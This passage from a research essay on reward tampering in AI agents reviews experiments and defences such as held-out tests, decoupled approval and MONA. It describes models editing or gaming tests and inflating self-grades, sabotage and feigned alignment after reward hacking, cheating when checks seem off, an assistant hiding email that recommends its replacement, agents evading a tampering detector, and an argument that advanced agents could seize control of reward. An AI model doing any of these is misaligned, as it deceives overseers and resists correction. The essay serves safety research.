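The delays are comparable only within each row, because the methods use different time units. Making tampering ten times rarer at the start multiplies the delay by about 9 under the ordinary policy gradient, 3 under GRPO scaling and 1.5 under replicator dynamics. If tampering is the only thing that makes the rewards differ, GRPO also cancels out the size of the gain from it. Tampering then spreads about as fast with a tiny gain as with a large one, so a developer would have to remove the gain completely to stop the spread.

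If training penalises the agent for moving away from its starting policy, as GRPO normally does, better starting values can lastingly limit tampering instead of only delaying it. With the ordinary policy gradient and a penalty of strength β, the odds of tampering, p/(1 − p), settle at their starting value multiplied by e^(1/β). If β is 0.2, the odds grow about 148-fold, so an agent that starts with a tampering probability of 0.001 settles at about 0.13, and one that starts at 0.01 settles at about 0.60. Both tamper far more often than they did at first, but the agent with better values still tampers less. Mroueh proves a similar result for GRPO, in which the final probability depends on the starting probability and is always above it.

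The model is too simple to predict how long a real training run would take. It treats values only as a low starting probability, so values in the model can't make the agent avoid situations where it might tamper. It also leaves out what the agent learns from other tasks, which could raise p suddenly. For example, an agent that has learned to exploit faulty tests in one program may be more likely to edit the tests in another.

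### Access in training and access afterwards

During training, reward changes the agent, so even an accidental act of tampering can make the next one more likely. Once the agent is deployed, its weights are usually fixed. If such an agent finds and changes a file containing its score, that doesn't make it more likely to tamper again. Access to the score at that stage therefore matters mainly if the agent already tends to seek a high score. People keep learning throughout life, so even for someone who first tries heroin at 40, the first dose can make another more likely.

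Some agents could keep learning in deployment. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* describes it as quite plausible that developers will keep training agents while people use them. If they do, access to an easy reward in deployment carries the same danger as access in training. Agents may also share a store of notes, and an agent that records a way to raise its score there could pass the method on to others without any change to their weights.

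An agent that learned to seek reward in training might also keep seeking it afterwards. It might act as if it were still in training, in case it was, or try to affect a later round of training. Fixed weights would stop the desire from growing but would not remove it.

Good behaviour in training is weak evidence that an agent has no desire for reward. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* points out that two agents can behave identically in training for different reasons, then act very differently in deployment. For example, an agent that cares about the task and one that cares about the score can both get what they want by doing the task well, as long as the grader is accurate. Apollo Research's *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) tries to distinguish these motives by changing what a model believes the grader rewards.

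Barzdukas and colleagues built a simple case in which rewarding one behaviour also changed another. They taught a small language model to answer multiple-choice questions as either of two characters. "Alice" answered questions labelled A and refused those labelled B, while "Bob" did the reverse. The questions were the same apart from their labels. At first the model played each character about half the time. The researchers then trained it by rewarding correct answers to A questions only, and it soon answered as Alice almost every time. Its accuracy rose from 40 to 63 per cent on A questions and fell from 40 per cent to zero on B questions.

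The researchers deliberately linked the two behaviours, and they do not expect natural failures to look much like this one. But a similar link could form by accident. If the same disposition led an agent to tamper with tests and to ignore its users' interests, rewarding the tampering would strengthen both behaviours, and the agent could then ignore its users' interests even where it had no access to its score.

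This supports a narrower version of step 6, in which developers prioritize securing the channel during training, before the agent has learned to seek reward. The drug evidence also supports this version, since restriction seemed to work best before people became dependent. Securing the channel only in deployment would be too late to prevent the agent from wanting reward, although it could still limit how the agent acted on that desire.

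### Where people and AI agents differ

The human cases are weaker evidence about AI agents than they seem, partly because some of the neglect comes from intoxication, withdrawal or lack of money rather than displacement. An AI agent has no known equivalent of withdrawal, so it should not become less able to work just because it loses access to its score. This difference weakens the comparison in step 5 and suggests that closing a reward channel late would not do the kind of harm that the OxyContin reformulation did. Substitution is still possible, because an agent that seeks a high score may look for another fault in the tests once developers have repaired the first.

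Craving may also be easier to satisfy in AI. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* argues that developers could easily satisfy some unintended preferences, and that refusing to do so could needlessly turn an AI against them. A person dependent on heroin usually needs more of it over time, and it is uncertain whether an AI's desire for reward would stay easy to satisfy.

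AI agents also lack the evolved drive that supports learned care in human parents, so they are less safe. Tomasik points out that if a drug is common enough for long enough, evolution favours animals that find it less rewarding. AI agents have no such evolutionary history with their reward channels.

*Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* suggests another protection in people. The part of the brain that learns to recognise other people's feelings may update only when someone is present. If so, a parent who spends the evening in a casino would not unlearn compassion there. In ordinary AI training, any rewarded action can change the same weights that hold the agent's good values. The brain mechanism is a hypothesis, but AI designers could try to copy it. Developers first train language models on human writing, which gives the models a partial substitute for evolved care and still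 strongly influences how they behave.

Rare behaviour matters much more in AI agents than in people because an agent can have many copies. A parent with a 1 in 1,000 chance of trying a drug on any evening will take almost three years, on average, to try it. If copies of an agent make 100,000 attempts a day in training, each with the same chance of tampering, about 100 attempts will involve tampering on the first day, and training will apply what those copies learn to all later copies.

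Most people resist an easy competing reward, but this gives only limited reassurance about AI agents. Among parents, much of the risk is concentrated in particular people, so many families may face almost none. Copies of one model share their weights and therefore their weaknesses. If each attempt carries an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of tampering, the chance of at least one case in 1,000 attempts is about 63 per cent. Copies also let the developer run the same situation thousands of times and measure how often tampering occurs, which no one could do with a single parent.

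Developers can also return to an earlier version of the agent, correct the reward and train it again, while no one can undo a parent's first year of drug use. They can test an agent's values before relying on them, for example by openly offering it a high reward for doing something harmful. This makes the advice in step 6 not to rely on values less convincing, since an agent's values may be easier to check than a parent's. However, repeated training against such tests can teach the agent to recognise them.

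An agent with access to its own code might also edit itself, since changing code is much easier than brain surgery. It might protect its good values from later training, or bad ones from the developer. Access to the training process could therefore be dangerous even if the agent didn't care about its reward.

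## What language models do when they can reach their own score

Researchers can put the same language model in the same situation hundreds of times and change only its access to the competing reward. Most such experiments use coding agents (language models that write and run programs), and the competing reward is usually passing a set of automated tests. Cheating on a test is different from abandoning care for a person, so these experiments show at most whether an agent keeps to its task and instructions when it could score better by departing from them.

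### Tests that an agent can pass only by cheating

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) is a set of coding tasks that an agent cannot pass honestly. The tasks come from LiveCodeBench, a set of programming puzzles, and SWE-bench, a set of real bugs in open-source software. A language model changed the tests so that they contradicted the written task. In the "one-off" version it altered one expected answer, for example changing a correct count of 2 to 3. In the "conflicting" version it added a second test that required a different answer from the first. Agents had instructions not to edit the tests, and to stop and explain if they found a faulty one. An agent could pass only by disobeying these instructions, so its pass rate measures how often it cheated.

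By default, agents working on the SWE-bench tasks could read and edit the tests. On the one-off version, GPT-5 cheated on 76 per cent of tasks, Claude Sonnet 3.7 on 70 per cent, Claude Opus 4.1 on 54 per cent and Claude Sonnet 4 on 48 per cent. On the conflicting version, GPT-5 cheated on 54 per cent, Opus 4.1 on 50 per cent and OpenAI's o3 on 49 per cent. GPT-5 cheated on only 2.9 per cent of the one-off puzzles, where it had no tools and so could not edit the test file. Most models cheated more on the puzzles when they had tools.

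Zhong and colleagues then hid the tests, and cheating fell to nearly zero for every model. This doesn't show that the agents had become more obedient, because the drop follows partly from the design: an agent can hardly match a wrong answer it has never seen. Hiding the tests also made agents worse at the original, solvable tasks, presumably because they could no longer use the tests to check their work.

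Read-only access to the tests restored the honest performance and stopped agents from editing them. It helped most with models such as Opus 4.1, because Claude models did more than 79 per cent of their cheating by editing tests. If Opus 4.1 had not used other tricks more often to compensate, its cheating rate on the conflicting tasks would have fallen from 50 per cent to about 10 per cent. OpenAI's models used a wider range of tricks, most of which still work when the tests are locked. GPT-5 once wrote an object that counted as equal to any text, so that two contradictory tests both passed. Using another trick when the tests are locked is substitution, as when OxyContin users moved to heroin, except that the agent already knew the other tricks.

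Instructions had a less consistent effect than hiding the tests. On the conflicting puzzles, GPT-5 cheated 92 per cent of the time under a loose instruction and 1 per cent under the strictest one, which told it to stop if a test was wrong. o3's rate fell from over 85 per cent to 33. But on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, a similar change in instructions lowered GPT-5's rate only from 66 to 54 per cent, and Opus 4.1's from 55 to 50.

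Letting agents end the task by flagging it for a human worked better for some models. GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54 to 9 per cent and o3's from 49 to 12, although Opus 4.1's changed much less. The tests were as easy to reach as before. Some of the cheating probably came from making agents keep trying at an impossible task, since allowing several attempts instead of one raised the average rate from 33 to 38 per cent.

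### When a model's own grade becomes its reward

In ImpossibleBench the models' weights stay fixed, so a successful cheat does not make the next one more likely. Africa and Ting studied the case where it does, by training two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, for 500 rounds on each of three tasks: judging whether a film review was positive, doing single-digit arithmetic, and summarising a news article in one sentence. The model graded its own answers in two of the three conditions, but its grade set the reward in only one of those two.

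The effect was largest for summaries. When Llama's grade of its own summaries set its reward, the reward rose to about 0.95 out of 1, while the outside score was about 0.05, compared with about 0.20 without self-grading. Africa and Ting define grade inflation as the average self-grade minus the average outside score. For summaries, it was about 0.92 when the grade set the reward and 0.55 when it did not. The difference of 0.37 is the effect of controlling the reward.

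The remaining 0.55 may partly come from the outside measure, which counts how many words a summary shares with a reference summary. A good summary in different words gets a low score, so a model that grades it highly is not necessarily overconfident. On the film reviews, where the right answer is clear, inflation was only about 0.20 even when the grade set the reward. Mistral inflated its grades in arithmetic but still got about 75 per cent of the sums right, so taking the easy reward did not always stop a model from doing the task.

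Africa and Ting also prove that, if a top grade is always available and honest work always earns less, always awarding the top grade earns the most reward. The top grade earns the maximum of 1 in every round, so an honest answer that earns at most r loses at least 1 − r and can't make it up later. The proof doesn't show that training will find this policy. In the experiment, finding it was easy because the model had to state a grade every time. An agent that would have to break into a grader might never try, as in the two-action example.

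### What models learn from rewards they can hack

In November 2025 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported an experiment in the company's production training environments. They told a model about ways to hack coding tasks, either in its prompt or through invented documents, and then trained it on tasks where the hacks worked. The model learned to hack and began to misbehave on unrelated tests, for example by sabotaging work or pretending to share its developers' aims. Telling the model during training that hacking was acceptable reduced this other misbehavior. What the hack means to the model therefore seems to matter, as well as the reward it brings.

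In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) repeated the experiment at the UK AI Security Institute with four open models, two from the Olmo family and two from OpenAI's GPT-OSS family. In one version, the prompt described three hacks and asked the model not to use them. Training still rewarded the hacks, and all four models learned to hack under most training settings.

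In the other version, the prompt didn't mention the hacks, but the models had first been trained on about 70,000 invented documents describing them. Both Olmo models learned to hack and neither GPT-OSS model did. The same hacks would have earned all four models the same reward, so having access to them wasn't enough to make a model learn to use them. The GPT-OSS models may never have tried them.

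The wider misbehaviour was much less consistent than the hacking. Golechha and colleagues used six tests of misalignment, one of which measures how often a model frames a colleague. After two training runs with the documents and the same set-up, the smaller Olmo model did this 65 per cent of the time in one case and 39 per cent in the other. The figures for the larger Olmo model were 25 and 15 per cent. Averaged over all six tests, the rate of misbehaviour was under 13 per cent even in the worst of these runs. When the researchers combined the documents with the prompt, the larger GPT-OSS model misbehaved less than before.

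Another 2026 experiment left out the invented documents and used a greater variety of tasks. Kimi K2.5 and the larger GPT-OSS model learned to hack often, but they showed almost no new misbehaviour on the same six tests. The documents could explain the difference if they led models to associate hacking with bad character, but so could the change in tasks. Either way, a model can learn to take an easy reward in one setting without losing its other learned values.

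Hacking itself spreads more readily to new tasks. Taylor, Chua and colleagues trained models on examples of harmless hacks, and the models then used new hacks and in some cases became misaligned more broadly. In EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, models trained on some exploits became better at others. GPT-OSS models used the new exploits more often whether or not anyone asked them to, while Qwen models did so only when asked. The Qwen models seem to have learned how to use the exploits without becoming inclined to, much as anaesthetists know how to inject opioids but rarely misuse them.

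*Countdown-Code* reports that models picked up reward hacking when only 1 per cent of the examples they learned from contained it. Later reinforcement learning amplified the behaviour and spread it to other kinds of task. The two-action model predicts this if the examples raise the starting probability of tampering.

Training on reasoning problems has a similar effect even when no one intends to teach hacking. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) compared four pairs of open models before and after such training. In each pair, the later model exploited its instructions 32 to 170 per cent more often. The average rise was 301 per cent in coding settings and 43 per cent elsewhere. Some of the rise reflects greater skill, because the earlier models sometimes could not get far enough into a task to cheat.

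### Instructions and restricted access compared

Ludwig, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) give the clearest comparison of the two safeguards in *Shortcutting the Fix*. They gave three open models 300 real bugs to repair, with and without internet access, and with and without an instruction to work out the solution independently. The instruction forbade looking up the finished repair online, in the project's history or in local files, or reproducing it from memory. The same three models then read the full record of each attempt and voted on whether the agent had tried a shortcut and whether the shortcut had worked. The table gives the percentage of attempts in which the agent tried a shortcut, then the percentage in which the shortcut worked.

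| Instruction | Internet | DeepSeek V4 Flash | GLM-5.3 Flash | Qwen3.8 Flash Next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Open | 61, 44 | 85, 71 | 90, 79 |
| Ordinary | Closed | 59, 25 | 83, 24 | 91, 34 |
| Work independently | Open | 14, 6 | 10, 4 | 14, 9 |
| Work independently | Closed | 14, 6 | 9, 4 | 13, 9 |

Closing the internet connection made shortcuts succeed less often but hardly changed how often agents tried them. The instruction reduced both attempts and successes, and closing the connection as well added almost nothing. Overall, GLM repaired 88 per cent of the bugs with an open connection and the ordinary instruction, and 75 per cent with either safeguard.

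This seems to favour values over access, but the comparison is uneven. The ordinary instruction did not forbid looking things up, and a human programmer who found an existing repair online might sensibly use it. Many agents may have stopped because they now knew the rule. Closing the connection also could not stop agents from using repairs they remembered. On a second set of 113 bugs, closing the connection cut successful shortcuts from 6 per cent to zero for GLM and from 7 per cent to zero for Qwen, though the agents still tried them in more than half of their attempts. DeepSeek's success rate rose from 17 to 24 per cent, perhaps because it relied more on memory.

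In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) sealed the environment more thoroughly. Nine models each made three attempts at 20 hard tasks from large software projects, with no internet connection, no later versions in the project's history and no permission to change files. Nearly every model still searched for the answer. One DeepSeek agent reasoned that it was probably in a benchmark, then looked for deleted versions of the code, tested the blocked connection and searched the whole disk for another copy. Gui treats this as a habit from earlier training in environments that leaked their answers, which continued after restricted access made it useless.

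Claude Opus 4.8 was the exception. Gui recorded only one suspicious act by it, a check of installed software on a task where such a check is normal. The model had the same tools and sealed environment as the others, so access can't explain the difference. However, Gui's definition of cheating is broad enough to include listing some standard system folders, so some of the other models' searches may not have been attempts to cheat. Gui didn't test any GPT models.

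Opus 4.8 has not always resisted. In an example from Cursor, a company that makes a coding tool, an Opus 4.8 agent with internet access looked up which files the official repair had changed and then reproduced the repair. This shows that a model can pass a strict test in a sealed environment and still take a shortcut elsewhere. The tasks and instructions also differed, so the example does not prove that internet access caused the shortcut.

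In an older check of SWE-bench, NIST, the US standards agency, reviewed the records of several 2025 models on 498 tasks. It found two cases in which o3 had read a newer version of the code and used it to solve the task, and none for GPT-5, o4-mini, Claude Opus 4 or DeepSeek's R1. NIST counted only one kind of shortcut, but its figure is far below those Ludwig and colleagues reported for agents using newer models. The difference suggests that access alone does not determine how often models look up answers.

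Trained values also affect how well an instruction works. The digest *Reward Hacking* gives figures from Anthropic's published safety assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, which was no longer the company's newest model by late 2026. On impossible coding problems, Mythos Preview hacked 37.5 per cent of the time with no special instruction and 20 per cent when told not to. The same instruction cut the earlier Opus 4.6's rate from 45 to 37.5 per cent. On impossible tasks that involved operating a computer screen, the instruction cut Mythos Preview's rate from 13.3 to 3.8 per cent but raised Opus 4.6's rate from 24 to 31.6 per cent. A developer who tested the instruction on only one model could badly misjudge its effect on the other.

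An agent may also respond to a change in the risk of detection. In a 2026 experiment, DeepSeek v4 Pro had to make a program faster without spoiling the images it produced, while the automatic check on the images was switched off. In one run, it decided to submit spoiled images. Researchers replayed that run from just before the decision. The model stopped cheating when they told it the check was back on, and mostly went on cheating when they told it the check was still off. The model, the task and the previous work were the same each time, so the model's belief about the check made the difference. Only 2 of the 77 original runs ended in this kind of cheating, so the replay shows what can influence a model that is already close to cheating, not how most runs go.

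### Experiments that come closer to neglecting a person

Cheating on ImpossibleBench is like a parent lying on a school form, which is weak evidence of whether that parent would leave a child in a car. A closer test of care would give an agent someone to look after and a score it could raise only by neglecting them. None of the coding experiments does this, but Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues included settings in which a person has something to lose.

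In one setting, the model sorts a user's email and marks each message as worth reading or not. The third message comes from a colleague who recommends a better email assistant, which would replace the model. In a comparison version, the colleague recommends replacing a different assistant. If the model marks the colleague's message as not worth reading more often when the model itself would be replaced, it is putting its own standing ahead of the user's interest in a better tool. In another setting, a customer-service model has to send every customer a link for rating it, and it cheats if it leaves the link out more often for angry customers than for friendly ones.

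Every leading model the researchers tested cheated at least sometimes in most of the eight settings, with Grok 4 cheating most and the Claude models least. The figures for the email and customer-service settings may be too high, because the researchers counted any negative difference as zero. A model that hides both kinds of email equally often will sometimes appear to favour itself by chance, and the scoring rule removes the chance results in the other direction that would offset this. Telling models not to use the particular exploit reduced cheating for every model except Claude Sonnet 3.7, which had cheated little to begin with. In a sales setting, where a model could reach its quota by recording false sales, the instruction brought cheating almost to zero. Real users can't usually name every exploit in advance, so the effect would probably be smaller outside the laboratory.

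These models had a motive to look good, but they received no reward for hiding the email, and the user's loss was small. In another test, a user asked Gemini 3.5 Flash what was in a folder and told it not to look outside that folder, but the model often read a file elsewhere that contained a secret number. This looks more like curiosity than a search for a score. Of these cases, it is the closest to an agent following a stimulus it prefers against a user's wishes, but the user lost only control over where the model looked.

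Framing a colleague would do much more harm, although the colleague in Golechha's test is fictional. The Olmo models had earned reward for hacking code, not for framing people, and their willingness to harm someone appeared afterwards. If an agent that looked after people changed in a similar way, it would resemble the parent whose years of drug use have weakened the attachment itself, and removing the easy reward by then might not bring the care back.

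## Ways to secure an agent's reward channel and what they cost

Suppose a developer trains a coding agent to repair bugs. The agent edits files, a test program runs the repaired code, another program stores the result as a 1 or a 0, and the training program uses that number to change the agent's weights. The agent could interfere with any of these steps, and protecting one may not protect the others.

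| Point in the channel | How an agent could affect it | Main protection | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment | Changing what the grader will see instead of doing the task | Grading on a separate machine | The agent's work still reaches the grader |
| Tests or raters | Editing the tests, fitting the work to them or swaying the rater | Write protection, held-out tests, independent raters | Faults in the tests and in the raters' judgement |
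| Stored score | Overwriting the number | Storage that the agent has no permission to change | Scores that were wrong before anyone stored them |
| Training step | Altering the training program or choosing which attempts count | Separate accounts and human review of changes | Agents whose job includes writing training code |

In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Everitt, Hutter and colleagues distinguish changes to the rule that calculates reward from changes to the information that goes into it. They imagine a self-driving car that finds a fault in its GPS receiver that lets it appear to have arrived without moving. Locking the reward program and the stored score would not help, because both are working correctly.

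### Separate graders and held-out tests

A developer can grade an agent's work on a separate machine by copying the finished files to a clean computer, adding an untouched copy of the tests and running them there. Any changes the agent made to its own copy of the tests then have no effect on its reward. The agent's code still runs on the grading machine, so the developer must treat it as untrusted and prevent it from changing the score. Grading this way takes extra computing time, and some work, such as a repair to a live database, is hard to move to another machine.

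Write protection is less burdensome, but it only prevents editing, and some of the models that Zhong and colleagues tested had other ways to cheat. Held-out tests, which the agent never sees, make it harder for the agent to tailor its work to the tests, but hiding every test also made agents worse at tasks they could solve without cheating. A developer can avoid some of that loss by giving the agent one set of tests for checking its work and using a hidden set for the reward.

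Hidden tests can still be unfair or become less reliable with reuse. If a test checks for something that the task did not mention, an honest agent loses reward. If developers use the same tests to grade thousands of attempts, the agent gradually learns from its rewards what passes, even though it never reads the tests. Developers therefore need a steady supply of new tests, which take skilled people time to write.

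An agent's assessment of its own work should also not affect its reward, since that link accounted for much of the grade inflation in Africa and Ting's experiment. They warn that cutting the link may not be enough for a model that understands its situation. Such a model might still inflate its grades because people use them to decide whether to release it. A second copy of the model would be a poor replacement grader because it would probably share the first copy's blind spots.

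### Judging plans by the present reward rule

These measures make tampering harder but leave the agent with something to gain from it. Everitt and colleagues describe how to remove the gain for an agent that plans ahead. An ordinary agent of this kind tries to maximise:

R(S₁; Θ₁) + R(S₂; Θ₂) + R(S₃; Θ₃) + …

S is the state of the world at each step, Θ is the reward rule in force at that step, and R is the resulting reward. The agent can increase the total by improving the world or by changing the later rules. Everitt and colleagues' agent judges all future states by the rule in force when it makes the plan:

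R(S₁; Θ₁) + R(S₂; Θ₁) + R(S₃; Θ₁) + …

An agent that judges outcomes by its current rules gains nothing directly from changing the rules it will have later. The parent in Tomasik's example similarly judges the happiness machine by what they value before entering it.

Whether an agent accepts correction can depend on how it plans for changes to its reward rule. In one example, an agent on a small grid should bring diamonds to a goal area, but its first reward rule mistakenly favours rocks. A user on one square will correct the rule if the agent passes, and on other squares the agent can change the rule itself. An ordinary agent changes the rule to make rocks and diamonds equally valuable, then collects both. An agent that judges plans by the present rule may foresee that a correction would stop it from collecting rocks, and so avoid the user. But if it plans as though it will always follow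 the present rule, it has no reason to avoid the user, so it accepts the correction and collects diamonds.

Everitt and colleagues did not run experiments, but *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) turned the idea into a practical training method. When the agent receives an unexpected reward, the method trains two temporary copies of it, one with the new experience and one without. It scores both using the agent's current estimate of reward, and discards the experience if the copy trained on it scores lower.

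In their version of the rocks and diamonds task, the agent gets 1 per step for a diamond in the goal area and −1 for a rock, but a switch changes the recorded reward for a rock to 10. Ten steps with a rock in the goal area then give a recorded reward of 100, but the agent's earlier estimate values them at −10. The copy that has learned to push rocks therefore scores badly on that estimate, and the agent discards the experience.

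In all seven tasks, four on grids and three with simulated robots, the method did about as well as training on the true reward, but it made training on the robot tasks 1.8 to 4.2 times slower. Freezing the early reward estimate worked as well in five of the seven tasks, so the method's check mattered mainly where that estimate contained errors. If the early estimate favours the wrong thing, the check may also lead the agent to reject a developer's correction for the same reason that it rejects tampering.

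An agent that judges plans by its present reward rule can still feed that rule false information. Everitt and colleagues imagine an agent that tapes pictures of diamonds over its camera lens. They suggest calculating reward from the agent's beliefs instead of the camera image, since the agent knows the pictures are fake. Developers would then have to read those beliefs accurately, which is difficult in a neural network. Opryshko and colleagues faced a similar problem in a task where a bucket made every square look like a watered tomato. Their method worked only when they gave it a world model that stayed accurate despite the bucket.

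### Asking about an action the agent did not take

Another approach replaces reward with a supervisor's approval, which takes an action's later consequences into account. Normally the supervisor judges the action the agent has just taken, so an action that corrupts the record of approval also corrupts its own score. In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) had the agent choose two actions independently, carry out one, and learn only from the supervisor's judgment of the other.

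Suppose the supervisor gives honest work 1 and tampering 0, and tampering adds 10 to whatever score the system is recording. If the system scores the action the agent took, work scores 1 and tampering scores 10. If the agent instead asks about a separately chosen action, and tampers 10 per cent of the time, a question about either action has the same 10 per cent chance of receiving the extra 10 points. This raises the average score of each by 1, so work averages 2 and tampering averages 1. Training still favours work by 1 point, as it would with a secure record, however often the agent tampers.

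Uesato and colleagues tested decoupled approval in a three-dimensional game in which an agent collects apples. The distance between two movable blocks stores the feedback, so the agent can change the feedback by moving a block.

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary reward with a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
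| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Ordinary reward, stored out of reach | 6% | 14.8 |

Putting the reward out of reach gave the highest score, and decoupled approval came close. The remaining 6 per cent of tampering probably comes mostly from agents accidentally bumping into the blocks. Decoupling worked less well with a different learning algorithm, reducing tampering from 26 to 12 per cent.

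The supervisor in this experiment was a neural network that had already learned from the true rewards. A human supervisor would be less accurate and would have to judge actions whose results never appear. The mathematical guarantee also assumes that tampering changes every answer by the same amount. The guarantee would fail if an action could raise the supervisor's rating of that action in particular.

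#### When a detector becomes part of the reward

In the experiment with the detector, the agent lost reward during training whenever the detector judged that it was probably tampering. Before this training, the detector caught every episode of tampering by an ordinary agent it had not seen. After training with the penalty, the agent tampered without triggering the detector in 46 per cent of episodes.

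Language-model monitors could fail in the same way. Zhong and colleagues found that they caught 86 to 89 per cent of cheating on programming puzzles and 42 to 65 per cent on larger software tasks. In the earlier example, an uncaught hack gained 1 and a caught one lost 3. Catching 42 per cent would make the average gain 0.58 − 1.26, or −0.68, enough to discourage tampering. But this calculation assumes that monitors keep catching the same share after training has penalised the kinds of cheating they recognise.

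A developer can instead use the detector only to decide whether to release an agent, as Uesato and colleagues suggest. The agent then gets no reward for evading it. But a failed check may waste an expensive training run, and retraining until an agent passes would bring back some of the pressure to evade the detector.

### Rewarding one step at a time

Some reward hacks take several steps and earn reward only at the end. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) introduced myopic optimization with non-myopic approval (MONA), which trains an agent to choose each step without regard to the rewards for later steps. The agent maximises the immediate reward plus approval that an overseer gives to steps that seem useful for the future. It can still learn long plans if the overseer understands why each step helps.

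One test of MONA, Camera Dropbox, is a grid on which an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the game when it detects a box going in, so an agent that blocks the camera can push in two. Each box adds 1 to the agent's reward and each step subtracts 0.01. If pushing in one box takes 10 steps, and blocking the camera and pushing in two takes 30, the rewards are 0.9 and 1.7, so ordinary training favours blocking the camera. Under MONA, training gives the agent no reason to block the camera, because doing so earns no immediate reward and the overseer sees no use in it.

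*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) repackages published results for further experiments. In those results, the agent hacked its reward in 91.5 per cent of cases after ordinary training. After MONA it never did, and it completed the task as intended 99.9 per cent of the time. Heath then replaced the perfect overseer with one that had learned to predict good and bad behaviour. In the best run the agent still never hacked, but it did the task properly only 11.9 per cent of the time. That run had 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, so the agent may not have had time to learn either the task or the hack.

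Farquhar and colleagues also tested a language model that wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Ordinary training led the model to write correct but very easy tests. Its training score was high, but its code did badly on held-out tests. With MONA, the model had a lower training score and wrote better code.

MONA's main drawback is that an agent will not learn a good strategy that the overseer can't recognise. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move that top players first took for a blunder and later judged brilliant. An overseer who had to approve each move in advance might have rejected it. MONA also doesn't prevent hacks that take only one step, such as flattering a user in a single answer. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the models of early 2025, which they thought developers could still monitor well enough.

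Under MONA, the overseer has to judge a step by how promising it looks, without observing the result. Farquhar and colleagues tested this with a model that summarised loan applications without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then made a decision from the summary. In the data, nationality always predicted the right decision, so using it increased the reward. With ordinary training, the model still conveyed nationality indirectly in its summaries, while MONA prevented this. When the researchers based approval on the decisions that a frozen copy of the model made from the summaries, the hidden use of nationality returned, so more realistic feedback can undo the protection.

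### People as part of the reward channel

Decoupled approval and MONA both rely on a supervisor, and for many tasks the supervisor has to be a person. Developers can lock a test file without making it less useful, but they can't seal a person off from an agent that is supposed to help them, because helping someone affects them. A good tutor changes what a student knows and perhaps what the student thinks of the tutor. If the student's rating is the reward, better teaching and flattery can both increase it.

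Farquhar and colleagues show that an agent trained with MONA no longer gains from influencing future rewards, but it can still gain by influencing the approval for its present step. Everitt and colleagues describe agents that treat human feedback as evidence about what people want. These agents have no reason to falsify the evidence, but they may seek more of it and could press a user too hard for answers.

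Developers can reduce the problem by using a judge the agent hasn't influenced. For the tutor, an examiner could mark a test without knowing who taught the student. This would protect against flattery but miss anything the test doesn't measure, such as whether the student still enjoys the subject. A teacher who reads the lessons could judge that, but the agent's words could then influence the teacher.

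### Other routes and stronger agents

Closing one route may lead an agent to use another, as some OxyContin users turned to heroin. Suppose an agent begins by editing tests in 1 attempt in 100 and using some other hack in 1 in 1,000, and the gain from each is the same. In the earlier two-action model, locking the tests would make widespread tampering take about nine times as long to develop but would not prevent it. Developers who kept looking for other routes could use that time to find and close the second one.

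Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argue that advanced agents will have a reason to look for new routes to reward. Suppose developers send an agent a large reward whenever they like the state of the world. The agent might conclude either that its goal is to bring about that state or that its goal is to have the reward sent. Every reward it has received fits both conclusions. If it sends itself a reward as a test, the reward arrives, which fits only the second. An agent that plans for reward could therefore decide to take control of how reward is sent.

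An article for The Decoder concludes that deploying a sufficiently advanced agent that treats reward as information about its goal would probably be incompatible with humanity's survival. The argument is about an idealised agent. If Turner is right that training often produces agents with other goals, it may not apply to them. But developers can't yet reliably tell from good behaviour which kind of agent they have, so they have reason to prepare for both.

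Everitt and colleagues do not expect isolation or encryption to keep working indefinitely as agents become more capable. Methods that remove the gain from tampering should last longer, because they do not depend on keeping the agent out. They can still fail as capability grows. Decoupled approval, for example, assumes an accurate supervisor, but a more capable agent might do things the supervisor can't understand or might change the supervisor's mind.

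### Training values to resist temptation

These limits are the best argument for training good values instead. An agent takes its values into situations its developers did not foresee, including conversations with people who cannot be isolated from it. Good values could also lead an agent to report a fault in its tests, which locking the test files would not do.

Removing the gain from tampering may also leave the tendency to tamper in place. Farquhar and colleagues point out that a model may hack because of a character it acquired elsewhere, even if its present training gives it no incentive. An agent that already seeks high scores could keep looking for ways to get them under MONA.

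An accident in the loan experiment shows that an earlier tendency can withstand a reward. In one run, Farquhar and colleagues mistakenly reversed the monitor's penalty, which rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, but it still didn't. They think the model already tended to avoid mentioning nationality, and so rarely tried it during training. However, it kept covertly using nationality to make unfair decisions that scored better, so a developer who checked only what it wrote would have had too much confidence in its values.

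A developer could train an agent to resist shortcuts by giving it tasks with an obvious shortcut and rewarding it for reporting the shortcut. The grader must be able to detect when the agent takes the shortcut without reporting it. Otherwise, training may reward agents that report some shortcuts and hide others, so training good values also depends on a sound reward channel.

When the reward channel has a fault, developers can limit the damage by telling the model during training that hacking is acceptable, as MacDiarmid and colleagues did. This is called inoculation prompting. Training may strengthen disobedience along with the hack if the model was told not to hack, but a permitted hack involves no disobedience. The model still learns to hack, however, and may do so even without permission. Fixing a known fault is therefore better, but inoculation might help with faults that developers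 have missed.

### Protection while values form

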